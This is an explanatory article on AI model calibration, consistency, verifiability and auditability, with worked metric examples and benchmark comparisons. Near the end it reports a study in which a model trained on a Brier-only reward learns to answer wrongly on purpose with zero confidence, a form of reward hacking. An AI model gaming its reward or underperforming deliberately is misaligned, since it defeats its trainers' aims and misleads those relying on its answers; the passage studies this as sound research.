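# Whether more capable AI models are more auditable, calibrated and verifiable

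## What do calibration, consistency, verifiability and auditability mean?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which yields a base model. Further training (post-training) turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, writes code and solves problems. Developers compare models on standard tests called benchmarks, which measure how much each model can do. Scores have risen fast, but they do not show whether a user can trust the confidence attached to an answer (calibration), whether the same request will succeed again (consistency), whether someone else can check the answer (verifiability), or whether someone else can find out how the system behaves and why (auditability). A model can have any one of these properties without the others.

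### Four meanings of "more capable"

Capability is how much a model can do, and benchmark scores come closest to measuring it. People also call a model more capable when it is larger, was released later, or writes out more reasoning before it answers. These are proxies, and they often rank models differently from one another.

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. For years, size was a good guide to capability. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) reports that OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, but that by the end of 2024 the leading models had shrunk to roughly a tenth of GPT-4's size. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which the top score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405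 billion parameters, scores 129.0 on that index, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, released 21 months later with 35 billion parameters, scores 145.0.

A later release date doesn't guarantee a higher score either. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant twelve days later, but the newer model scores 143.6 and the older one 158.7. Reasoning also affects scores. In July 2025 Alibaba published two versions of its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same day. The one that reasons at length before answering scores 144.8, and the other scores 139.0. Even a single model's results depend on how much it is allowed to write. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated hacking exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens (the word fragments that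 models read and write).

Much of the disagreement comes from post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that GPT-5 took less computing power to train than its predecessor. GPT-5 still scores higher on the index, at 150.0 against 137.6, because OpenAI had put its effort into new post-training methods on a smaller model. Measures of the base model alone, such as log-perplexity (also called pretraining loss), miss such gains. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains log-perplexity with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to "chocolate" is averaged with the results of many other such predictions. Lower is better. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are 21 points apart on the index, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity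 As Measure of Intelligence*, observes from figures OpenAI published in November 2026 that they predict text about equally well.

A finding about one kind of "more capable" may not hold for another. A study that compares small and large models of one family varies size while keeping the training recipe roughly fixed. Comparing this year's models with last year's mixes the effects of size, data, post-training and product decisions. Turning up the reasoning effort changes how much the model writes but not its parameters. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) therefore tests size and reasoning separately. Earlier studies it cites found that larger models often give better confidence estimates, though the gain depends on the task, and that reasoning helps on problems that call for it but has mixed effects on factual questions.

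### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A forecaster can be calibrated without discriminating. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

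The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into groups by confidence, say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each group take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, then average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in group $b$, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are that group's accuracy and mean confidence. Some benchmarks square the gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight.

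The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

Discrimination has its own measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pair every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie worth half:

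$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs the right answer wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{n_{\text{right}} \times n_{\text{wrong}}}$$

A score of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is what chance would give.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence in every answer, and gets 70 right. All the answers fall into one group, so the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. Each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier score and each wrong one contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the average is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. All 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. The table compares this case with two others that have the same 70 right answers.

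| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to all 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% to all 100 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 90% to the 70 right, 80% to the 30 wrong | 0.31 | 0.20 | 1 |

The middle row has a perfect ECE but is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, argue for this reason against relying on calibration alone, and add that calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the model. If a model gives 70% confidence to every answer and is right on 95% of history questions and 45% of law questions, its ECE on an even mix of the two is zero, even though it is badly overconfident on law. ECE also depends on accuracy, so a model that gets more answers right can look better calibrated even if its confidence hasn't changed.

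AUROC has the opposite weakness, since it depends only on the order of the confidences, not their size. The last row therefore scores a perfect 1 even though every wrong answer has 80% confidence. A user who accepts any answer above 75% confidence would accept all thirty wrong ones.

The Brier score responds to both faults. It is also a proper scoring rule, which is why *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test 15 leading models. If an answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for a confidence of $c$ is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. This is lowest when $c = p$, so exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. But the score combines several things in one number. When all the answers in a group share one confidence, it splits exactly into three parts: a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for sorting the answers into groups of differing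 accuracy (resolution), plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. The first row of the table breaks down as 0.04 − 0 + 0.21, and the last as 0.199 − 0.21 + 0.21. The totals are close even though the models are very different.

Real confidence signals can also have similar ECEs but different resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three signals and found ECEs of 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to rank. Yet agreement among repeated answers had more than twice the resolution of the model's stated confidence. The pooled figures come from somewhat different questions for each signal, so the exact ratio deserves some caution.

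### Where the confidence comes from

All these formulas require a confidence value, but a language model's answer does not come with one. Researchers get one in three main ways, which Matta and colleagues compared on a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen that reasons before answering.

The simplest method is to ask the model, after it has answered, for the probability that its answer is correct. This works on any model, including those that outsiders can reach only through a company's service, and it is the closest method to what an ordinary user sees. However, the reported probabilities tend to cluster near the maximum. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small assistant models of 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The wording of the request also affects the numbers, but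 *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that better prompts alone do not reliably remove the overconfidence.

Another way is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability that the model gives to "true" as its next word. Dividing that probability by the combined probability of "true" and "false" gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The method needs access to these probabilities, which many commercial services withhold.

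Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times. Matta and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question, used a language model to group those that meant the same thing, and took the share that agreed with a particular answer as its confidence. If 12 of 16 answers name the same city, that city gets 75%. This takes many times the computing power, and it relies on the assumption that variation between answers reflects uncertainty. A model that has thoroughly learnt a falsehood will repeat it in all 16 answers, so the method will assign that wrong answer 100% confidence.

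On 1,500 short factual questions, the AUROC was 0.559 for the requested number, 0.596 for the probability of "true" and 0.825 for agreement. The same model's confidence scores therefore separate its right answers from its wrong ones either barely better than chance or quite well, depending on how confidence is measured. A claim that one model is better calibrated than another is hard to interpret without knowing the method, and even harder if the two models were measured with different methods.

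### Repeating the task

The sampling method works because a language model normally picks each next word partly at random, so that two runs of one request can differ. Consistency is the property of reaching the same outcome when someone repeats a task or rewords it slightly. Two measures with confusingly similar names bear on it. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

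$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

If a model succeeds on 90% of attempts, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, while the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Pass@4 matters to a mathematician who can recognise a correct proof and needs only one, while pass^4 matters to a company that lets a model handle refunds, because every refund has to be right.

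But a model's attempts at a task may not be independent. A model might succeed every time on nine tasks out of ten and fail every time on the tenth. Its average is again 90%, but now pass@4 and pass^4 are both 90%. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that such a model is much easier to work with than one that fails at random, because people can do the tenth task themselves, even though both models have the same average accuracy.

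"Confidence" is also ambiguous because a model's answers vary randomly between runs. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a puzzle on each run. Any particular answer it gives is either right or wrong, so an ideal confidence in that answer would be close to 1 or 0, not 60%. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate these two quantities and show that an estimate of the chance of solving is better for predicting pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct.

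### Verifiability and auditability

Verifiability is how easily someone other than the model can establish whether an output is correct. Auditability is how easily an outsider can find out how the system behaves and why, from its outputs, records, written reasoning or internal workings.

An answer can be verifiable even when the model that produced it is not auditable. If a model gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, anyone can confirm the answer in a minute by multiplying them, even if the model runs on a closed service whose owner publishes nothing about it. The reverse can also happen. A public scoring sheet might add up points for a patient's age, blood pressure and smoking, and give a 12% chance of a heart attack within ten years. An auditor can follow every step of the calculation, but nobody can verify that 12% is right for this patient, even after ten years, because either outcome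 is consistent with a 12% chance. The sheet's calibration can be tested only by comparing its predictions with the outcomes for many patients.

Consistency also affects auditability. Rabanser and colleagues describe an AI agent that fills customers' orders correctly every time, but sometimes charges the card before checking the stock and sometimes afterwards. Each order is easy to verify, but the process is hard for an auditor to certify because its sequence varies between runs.

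How auditable a system is also depends on who is examining it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk and disclose that evidence had been redacted. The public therefore has to trust METR's account of much of the evidence.

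### Two opposed expectations

There is good reason to expect these properties to improve as models do. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) traces the intelligence of modern AI mainly to training a predictor on a vast body of data. That training penalises confident mistakes and rewards probabilities that match how often things happen, so a better predictor should also be better at predicting its own errors. But the people and tools that check a system may not improve as quickly as the system does, and if they don't, it should become harder to check. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also takes this danger seriously. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he proposes that AI companies adopt common limits and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a particular milestone.

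## Are more capable models better calibrated?

More capable models usually do better on standard measures of calibration, but part of that gain comes from higher accuracy rather than a better ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Earlier findings

An image classifier gives a probability to each possible label, and the highest of these serves as its confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the classifiers of the time were overconfident. Similar reports suggested that newer, more accurate classifiers were worse calibrated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested a later generation and found that the newest classifiers were among the best calibrated, notably those without convolutions (operations that scan an image patch by patch). Larger models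 still tended to be worse calibrated, though less so than before. Neither size nor the amount of training fully explained the differences in calibration, which suggested that network design was a major cause.

Early results for language models were more encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models were better at judging whether their own answers were true or false. But today's assistants go through far more post-training, which can damage calibration.

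### Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. Each model gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100%. Scale AI then computes a calibration error, using the version of ECE that squares the gaps before averaging them, and reports it in percentage points. An error of 34 is therefore 0.34 on the scale used above.

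Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, looked into why these two models had much lower calibration errors than earlier models. The error for o1, from December 2024, was 83, because it was right 8.0% of the time with an average confidence of 93%. For o3, the error was 34, with 20.3% accuracy and 55% average confidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy was therefore about 50 percentage points smaller for o3 than for o1, with 38 points coming from lower confidence and 12 from higher accuracy.

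On a test that models mostly fail, lower confidence reduces calibration error even if it is unrelated to which answers are right. Han and colleagues checked for this by replacing every confidence with a random number from 0 to 100. This gave o3 an error of 36, not significantly different from the 34 it got with its own confidences, and reduced o1's error from 83 to 45. o3's own confidences were spread almost evenly over the whole range, and its accuracy did not clearly rise with them.

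The same team then tried GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems. All these models get about 96–97% of them right, so a calibrated model should be highly confident on nearly every question. o3 had a calibration error of 24, compared with 3 for o4-mini and 4 for o1, because o3's confidence averaged only 84%. When the researchers changed the prompt to ask for an explanation of the confidence score, o3 gave none, but it stopped reporting confidences below 50% and its error fell to 9. This small change of wording therefore removed more than half of o3's measured miscalibration. Both o3 and o4-mini were still more confident on GSM8K than on the exam, so their confidence partly reflected how difficult each test was as a whole.

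Calibration errors on the exam have not fallen steadily since. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* recorded an error of 50 for GPT-5 in August 2025, higher than o3's even though GPT-5 was more accurate. The table below adds three models from the May 2026 version of the article and the most accurate model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in autumn 2026. The last column gives the approximate error each model would have had if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer, which is the percentage of questions it got wrong.

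| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | 92 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 34 | 80 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| Most accurate, autumn 2026 | 54.8 | 39 | 45 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a much lower error than o1, but it does only about 3 points better than a model that is always certain, while o1 did 9 points better, so its entire improvement over o1 could come from accuracy. A model that is right about half the time would have an error of just under 30 if its confidences were random, so the most accurate model on the leaderboard also does worse than chance on this measure. The second-place model is right 46.5% of the time and has an error of 20, the lowest on the leaderboard, so high accuracy on the exam doesn't rule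 out reasonable calibration.

The way the exam was built also exaggerates the progress. Scale Labs accepted exact-answer questions for review only if several leading models of the time had answered them incorrectly. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong. If an examiner keeps only those 100, the model has 90% confidence and 0% accuracy on them. Later models were not used in this selection, so they would look better calibrated on the exam even if their confidence had not changed. A model also counts as overconfident if it confidently gives the true answer to a question whose answer key is wrong. According to the February 2026 version of the Wikipedia article, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

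On other tasks, newer models now err towards underconfidence. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) found that on a web search benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku were overconfident at every level of confidence, while GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.5 Opus were underconfident. GPT-5.4 reported 25% confidence on answers that were right 75% of the time. Kirgis suspects that OpenAI overcorrected for earlier models' overconfidence. ECE would not reveal this change, because it ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy.

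### How accuracy changes the score

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, by Yang and colleagues, explains why more accurate models tend to look better calibrated. Suppose a model attaches the same confidence $q$ to every answer and is right a fraction $a$ of the time. All its answers fall into one group, so

$$\text{ECE} = |a-q| \qquad\qquad \text{Brier} = a(1-q)^2+(1-a)q^2 = q^2 + a(1-2q)$$

Suppose two models both report 95% confidence in every answer. One is right 90% of the time and has an ECE of |0.90 − 0.95| = 0.05. The other is right 60% of the time and has an ECE of 0.35. Their Brier scores are 0.0925 and 0.3625. The more accurate model scores much better on both measures, even though the two models report identical confidence and neither model's confidence helps identify which answers are wrong.

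The problem does not depend on constant confidence. Let $\mu_1$ be a model's average confidence when it is right and $\mu_0$ its average when it is wrong. If every confidence group is overconfident, then

$$\text{ECE} = \mu_0 - a\,(1-\mu_1+\mu_0)$$

so ECE falls as accuracy rises, as long as the two averages stay the same. Imagine two models that claim 100% confidence for 90% of their right answers and half of their wrong ones, and 50% confidence for the rest. That makes $\mu_1$ = 0.95 and $\mu_0$ = 0.75. If one model is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, their ECEs are 0.27 and 0.11. Their AUROC is 0.70 in both cases, because accuracy does not affect how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones.

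Measurements on real models fit this account. Yang and colleagues compared eight pairs of models on five datasets. Across these 40 comparisons, differences in accuracy and differences in ECE had a correlation of −0.67 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.45). The further ahead a model was in accuracy, the lower its ECE usually was relative to the other model's. A more accurate model might also be better at judging its answers, so finding out how much of its lead in ECE is an artefact requires comparing models at equal accuracy.

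### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Three of the pairs differed in size: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The other five compared a model that reasoned at length with the same model when its reasoning was turned off or reduced. Of the five datasets, FreshQA and TriviaQA test factual knowledge, while GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro test reasoning and academic problem-solving. As described earlier, the researchers obtained confidences by asking for a number, reading the probability of "true", and measuring agreement among repeated answers. They then controlled for accuracy in three ways.

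- **Instance-aligned** comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, so the two have the same accuracy on what remains. In a typical comparison this kept 78% of the questions.
- **Distribution-aligned** comparison keeps every question but changes the weights. To bring a model from 90% accuracy down to 60%, each right answer counts as 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds of an answer, and each wrong one as 0.4/0.1, or four answers. The 95%-confident model above then has an ECE of 0.35, the same as its weaker rival.
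- **Candidate-aligned** comparison pools the two models' answers to each question and has both models rate every answer in the pool. Both are then judging the same material, instead of each judging its own work.

The effect varied a great deal from pair to pair. These are the ECEs of two pairs on TriviaQA when the researchers asked for a number, with GPT-OSS reasoning at its high setting:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Raw ECE | Instance-aligned | Distribution-aligned | Candidate-aligned |
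|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 41.4 | 0.328 | 0.270 | 0.328 | 0.284 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 71.7 | 0.206 | 0.276 | 0.400 | 0.186 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 60.3 | 0.250 | 0.270 | 0.311 | 0.257 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 78.8 | 0.118 | 0.114 | 0.170 | 0.114 |

Without controlling for accuracy, the larger Qwen model looks clearly better calibrated than the smaller one. With accuracy controlled, it is no better on shared outcomes and worse after reweighting, although it is still better at rating a common pool of answers. The larger GPT-OSS model does better than the smaller one on every measure.

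The ranking reversed in 265 of 720 comparisons (37%), which covered all combinations of models, datasets, confidence methods, metrics and controls. Because some raw differences were so small that chance could have flipped them, Yang and colleagues resampled the questions at random 2,000 times. Of the reversals, 122 (17% of all comparisons) appeared in at least 95% of the resamples. Reversals were much less common when the two models' accuracies were within 10 percentage points of each other, but above 10 points they did not become steadily more frequent as the gap widened.

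Longer reasoning gave similarly unstable results. On FreshQA, reasoning raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 26.8% to 36.1% and lowered the ECE of its stated confidence from 0.607 to 0.464. After reweighting, however, ECE was slightly higher with reasoning (0.655) than without it (0.610). Reasoning also raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, from 31.3% to 41.6%, but its ECE rose from 0.376 to 0.528 even before reweighting.

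The effect persisted when programs could earn partial credit. On APPS, a programming benchmark, the larger Qwen2.5 model's programs passed an average of 53.2% of the checks, and the smaller model's passed 31.7%. When the models predicted their own scores, the larger model's raw ECE was 0.080 lower (better) than the smaller model's, but 0.085 higher after reweighting.

Controlling for accuracy can create differences in calibration as well as remove them. Suppose one model always claims 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another always claims 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting the stronger model to 60% accuracy leaves its confidence at 90%, so its ECE rises to 0.30 while the weaker model's stays at zero. Instance alignment, which keeps only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong, favors the stronger model instead.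 If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 54% of the original questions and both are wrong on 4%, so each has 93% accuracy on the questions that remain. The stronger model then has an ECE of 0.03 and the weaker one 0.33. A reversal under either method shows that the ranking depends on how the comparison handles accuracy, but it doesn't show that the smaller model's confidence is a better guide to when it will be wrong.

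Candidate alignment avoids this problem because both models rate the same answers. When the researchers asked for a number, candidate alignment overturned 19% of the rankings on the knowledge datasets and 33% on the reasoning ones, compared with 44% and 58% for reweighting. This suggests that some of the advantage of larger models and reasoning models is real. Yang and colleagues conclude that raw scores exaggerate this advantage, not that such models are poorly calibrated. They tested only models with downloadable weights, all considerably weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so it is unknown how much raw scores exaggerate the advantage of those systems.

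The raw score is still the right one for some purposes. If someone's questions resemble the test, a model that states 95% confidence and is right 90% of the time will mislead them less than one that states 95% and is right 60% of the time, whatever the reason for the difference. But that benefit lasts only while the questions stay equally easy. If the stronger model is given harder problems, which it solves 60% of the time, and still states 95% confidence, its ECE will rise to 0.35, the same as the weaker model's.

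### Confidence in an answer and in the ability to solve a question

These comparisons measure response calibration, the accuracy of a model's confidence in one particular answer. Yang and colleagues also studied capability calibration in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. This is the accuracy of a model's estimate of its chance of answering a question correctly.

The distinction matters most when a user can try again. Reaching a better than 99% chance of at least one right answer takes six independent attempts if each has a 60% chance of success, and 21 if each has a 20% chance. Deciding how many attempts to make on a limited computing budget therefore requires an estimate of the chance of solving each problem, and Yang and colleagues found that capability-calibrated confidence improved such decisions. The two targets converge as a model becomes more consistent, because a model that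 solves a problem either always or never has the same chance of being right on any single attempt as on the problem overall.

### Long generated text

Calibration can also concern the words a model produces rather than the answers it gives. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* compares a model's log loss with its entropy. Log loss, the log-perplexity described earlier, measures how improbable human text is under the model. Entropy measures the same thing for text the model generates itself, so it shows how uncertain the model is as it writes. If the model's probabilities matched human writing, the two would be equal. In practice, entropy per step rises as a passage gets longer, because each word depends on the words before it and small errors accumulate, moving the text further from what a person would write.

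The study measured models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that they accumulated errors at similar rates, even though larger models have lower log loss. For text, the scaling exponents, which describe how quickly miscalibration falls with scale, were close to zero. With an exponent of 0.05, a hundredfold increase in scale would cut miscalibration by only about 20%, compared with 90% for an exponent of 0.5. A simplified theoretical model also gives a scaling exponent close to zero when the frequencies in the data follow a power law with an exponent near 1, meaning that a few items are very common and many are rare.

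This may explain why developers still use much the same remedy for large models as for small ones. They remove the least likely next words before the model picks one. This truncation keeps the text from drifting, but it makes the output less varied and increases log loss. The study proves that a model could in theory lower its entropy without increasing log loss if it had a tool that could learn to predict the entropy of the text still to come.

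## How does training after the base model change calibration?

Most of the models compared so far are finished assistants. Their base models are often well calibrated without any training aimed at calibration, and post-training can make their calibration worse or better, depending on what developers reward.

### Why predicting text should produce calibration

Training a base model lowers its log loss, the penalty for giving low probability to the words that come next. Suppose the model gives its favoured answer 70% probability on each of a set of questions, but those answers are right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability to 60%, and raising the alternatives in proportion, would increase the loss by ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154 when the favoured answer is right and reduce it by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288 when it is wrong. The average loss would fall by 0.4 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.154 = 0.023. Correcting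 any mismatch between confidence and accuracy lowers the average loss in this way, so training that keeps lowering the loss should eventually remove the mismatch.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, built a theory on this argument and tested it. They study semantic calibration, which counts answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", as one answer. They measure confidence by agreement among repeated answers, as described earlier, using 50 responses to each question. For example, if a model is semantically calibrated, then among questions where the most common answer makes up 70% of the responses, that answer is right 70% of the time.

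The theory predicts that a base model will be calibrated wherever it can easily learn to estimate, before writing anything, how likely its response is to have a given meaning. A language model writes one word at a time, so to make a "Paris" answer less likely, it has to change its probabilities from the first word on. It can only do this well if it can estimate in advance how likely its response is to mean "Paris". Making this estimate does not require the model to be able to judge whether Paris is correct.

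The argument rests partly on a theorem that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of its confidences, like the one from 70% to 60% above, would reduce its loss. It also assumes that training finds all the easy adjustments, for which Nakkiran and colleagues have only partial proofs. They therefore ran a direct test, attaching small trainable modules to Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and training each module to predict, from the question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. Models whose modules predicted this more accurately tended to be better calibrated.

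In more than 650 experiments on models of up to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated on school mathematics, harder mathematics, trivia and obscure facts. It made little difference how large they were or whether they replied with a word or a full sentence. Calibration error showed no correlation with accuracy, which the researchers used as a stand-in for scale, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. Earlier studies that found larger base models better calibrated mostly measured the probability of a single word, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Among overconfident assistants, error did fall as accuracy rose, but almost entirely because higher accuracy leaves less room for overconfidence.

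The theory also suggests why image classifiers have a mixed record. Developers of language models watch the loss on text held back from training and stop before it rises. Developers of classifiers care about the share of images labelled correctly and often keep training after the loss on held-back images starts rising, which can leave a classifier accurate but overconfident.

### What post-training does

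The best-known example of lost calibration is GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots accuracy against the probability that the model gave to each option, A to D, on a subset of the multiple-choice test MMLU. The base model's points lie almost on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. Post-training raised the ECE to 0.074. The plot covers only one model and one test, and it doesn't separate the stages of post-training.

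Nakkiran and colleagues come closer to isolating the cause by comparing three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The first is the base model. The second was also trained to imitate example conversations, using the same kind of loss as the base model, and it stayed fairly well calibrated. The third had this training followed by direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones, and it became significantly miscalibrated. The 2025 paper classes this method as reinforcement learning, although strictly speaking it is not. In their ICLR abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the miscalibration to instruction-tuning procedures more generally. Many of the other assistants they tested were overconfident too.

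Written reasoning also made even base models poorly calibrated on the mathematics questions. This fits the theory, because a model that has to work through a problem usually can't predict its final answer from the question alone. The base models became underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts at every problem reach the right answer and the rest give various wrong answers, the most common answer is always right, but its confidence is only 60%. Assistants that reasoned were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the harder ones.

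The standard reward for training models to reason gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which should make models overconfident. Suppose questions of some kind have two plausible answers, and A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. A text predictor minimises its loss by giving them probabilities of 60% and 40%. But a model that chose between them in those proportions would average a reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while one that always chose A would average 0.6, so training favours always choosing A. All 50 sampled responses then agree, and the measured confidence is 100% for answers that are right 60% of the time.

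The same reward does not depend on the confidence a model states in words. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used it to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two passages. One or both of those passages were removed from many of the questions to make some hard to answer. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The higher accuracy could explain that fall, because a model that always claims 100% confidence and is right 63% of the time has an ECE of 0.37. The AUROC was 0.50, so the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On six tasks outside the training data, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

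The base model's ECE of 0.53 is compatible with the finding that base models are calibrated, because the two studies measured different things. Learning to predict text shapes how often a model gives each answer, but does little to train it to state accurately how confident it is in its answers, as a percentage. Nakkiran's theory does not cover such percentages.

One remedy corrects a model's confidence after training, without changing the model. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model's confidence as the reference and needs no labelled answers. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as the reference, the method cut the ECE of GPT-4o, a much larger assistant, from 21.2% to 7.0%. On medical exam questions, it cut the ECE of a Llama 3.1 model that had gone through imitation and preference training from 25.2% to 5.4%.

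### A reward for honest confidence

Developers can also change the reward. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence $c$ with each answer, and subtract the Brier penalty from the usual reward. With $z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$R = z-(c-z)^2$$

If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the expected Brier penalty is $(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$, as shown earlier. Subtracting this from $p$ gives

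$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2-(c-p)^2$$

The second term disappears only when $c=p$. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the ordinary reward, the reward in every row would be 0.60. The $p^2$ term grows with $p$, so honest confidence in a better answer receives a higher reward than honest confidence in a worse one. Training therefore still rewards the model for finding the best answer it can.

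Without the reward for correctness, a model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. Under the Brier penalty alone, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, has an expected reward of −0.24. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets 0, the highest score possible. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that models learn to do this. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant on four sets of questions. With the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell below 0.1% on all of them. With the combined reward, its accuracy on the mathematics set BigMath stayed within about a point of what the ordinary reward achieved.

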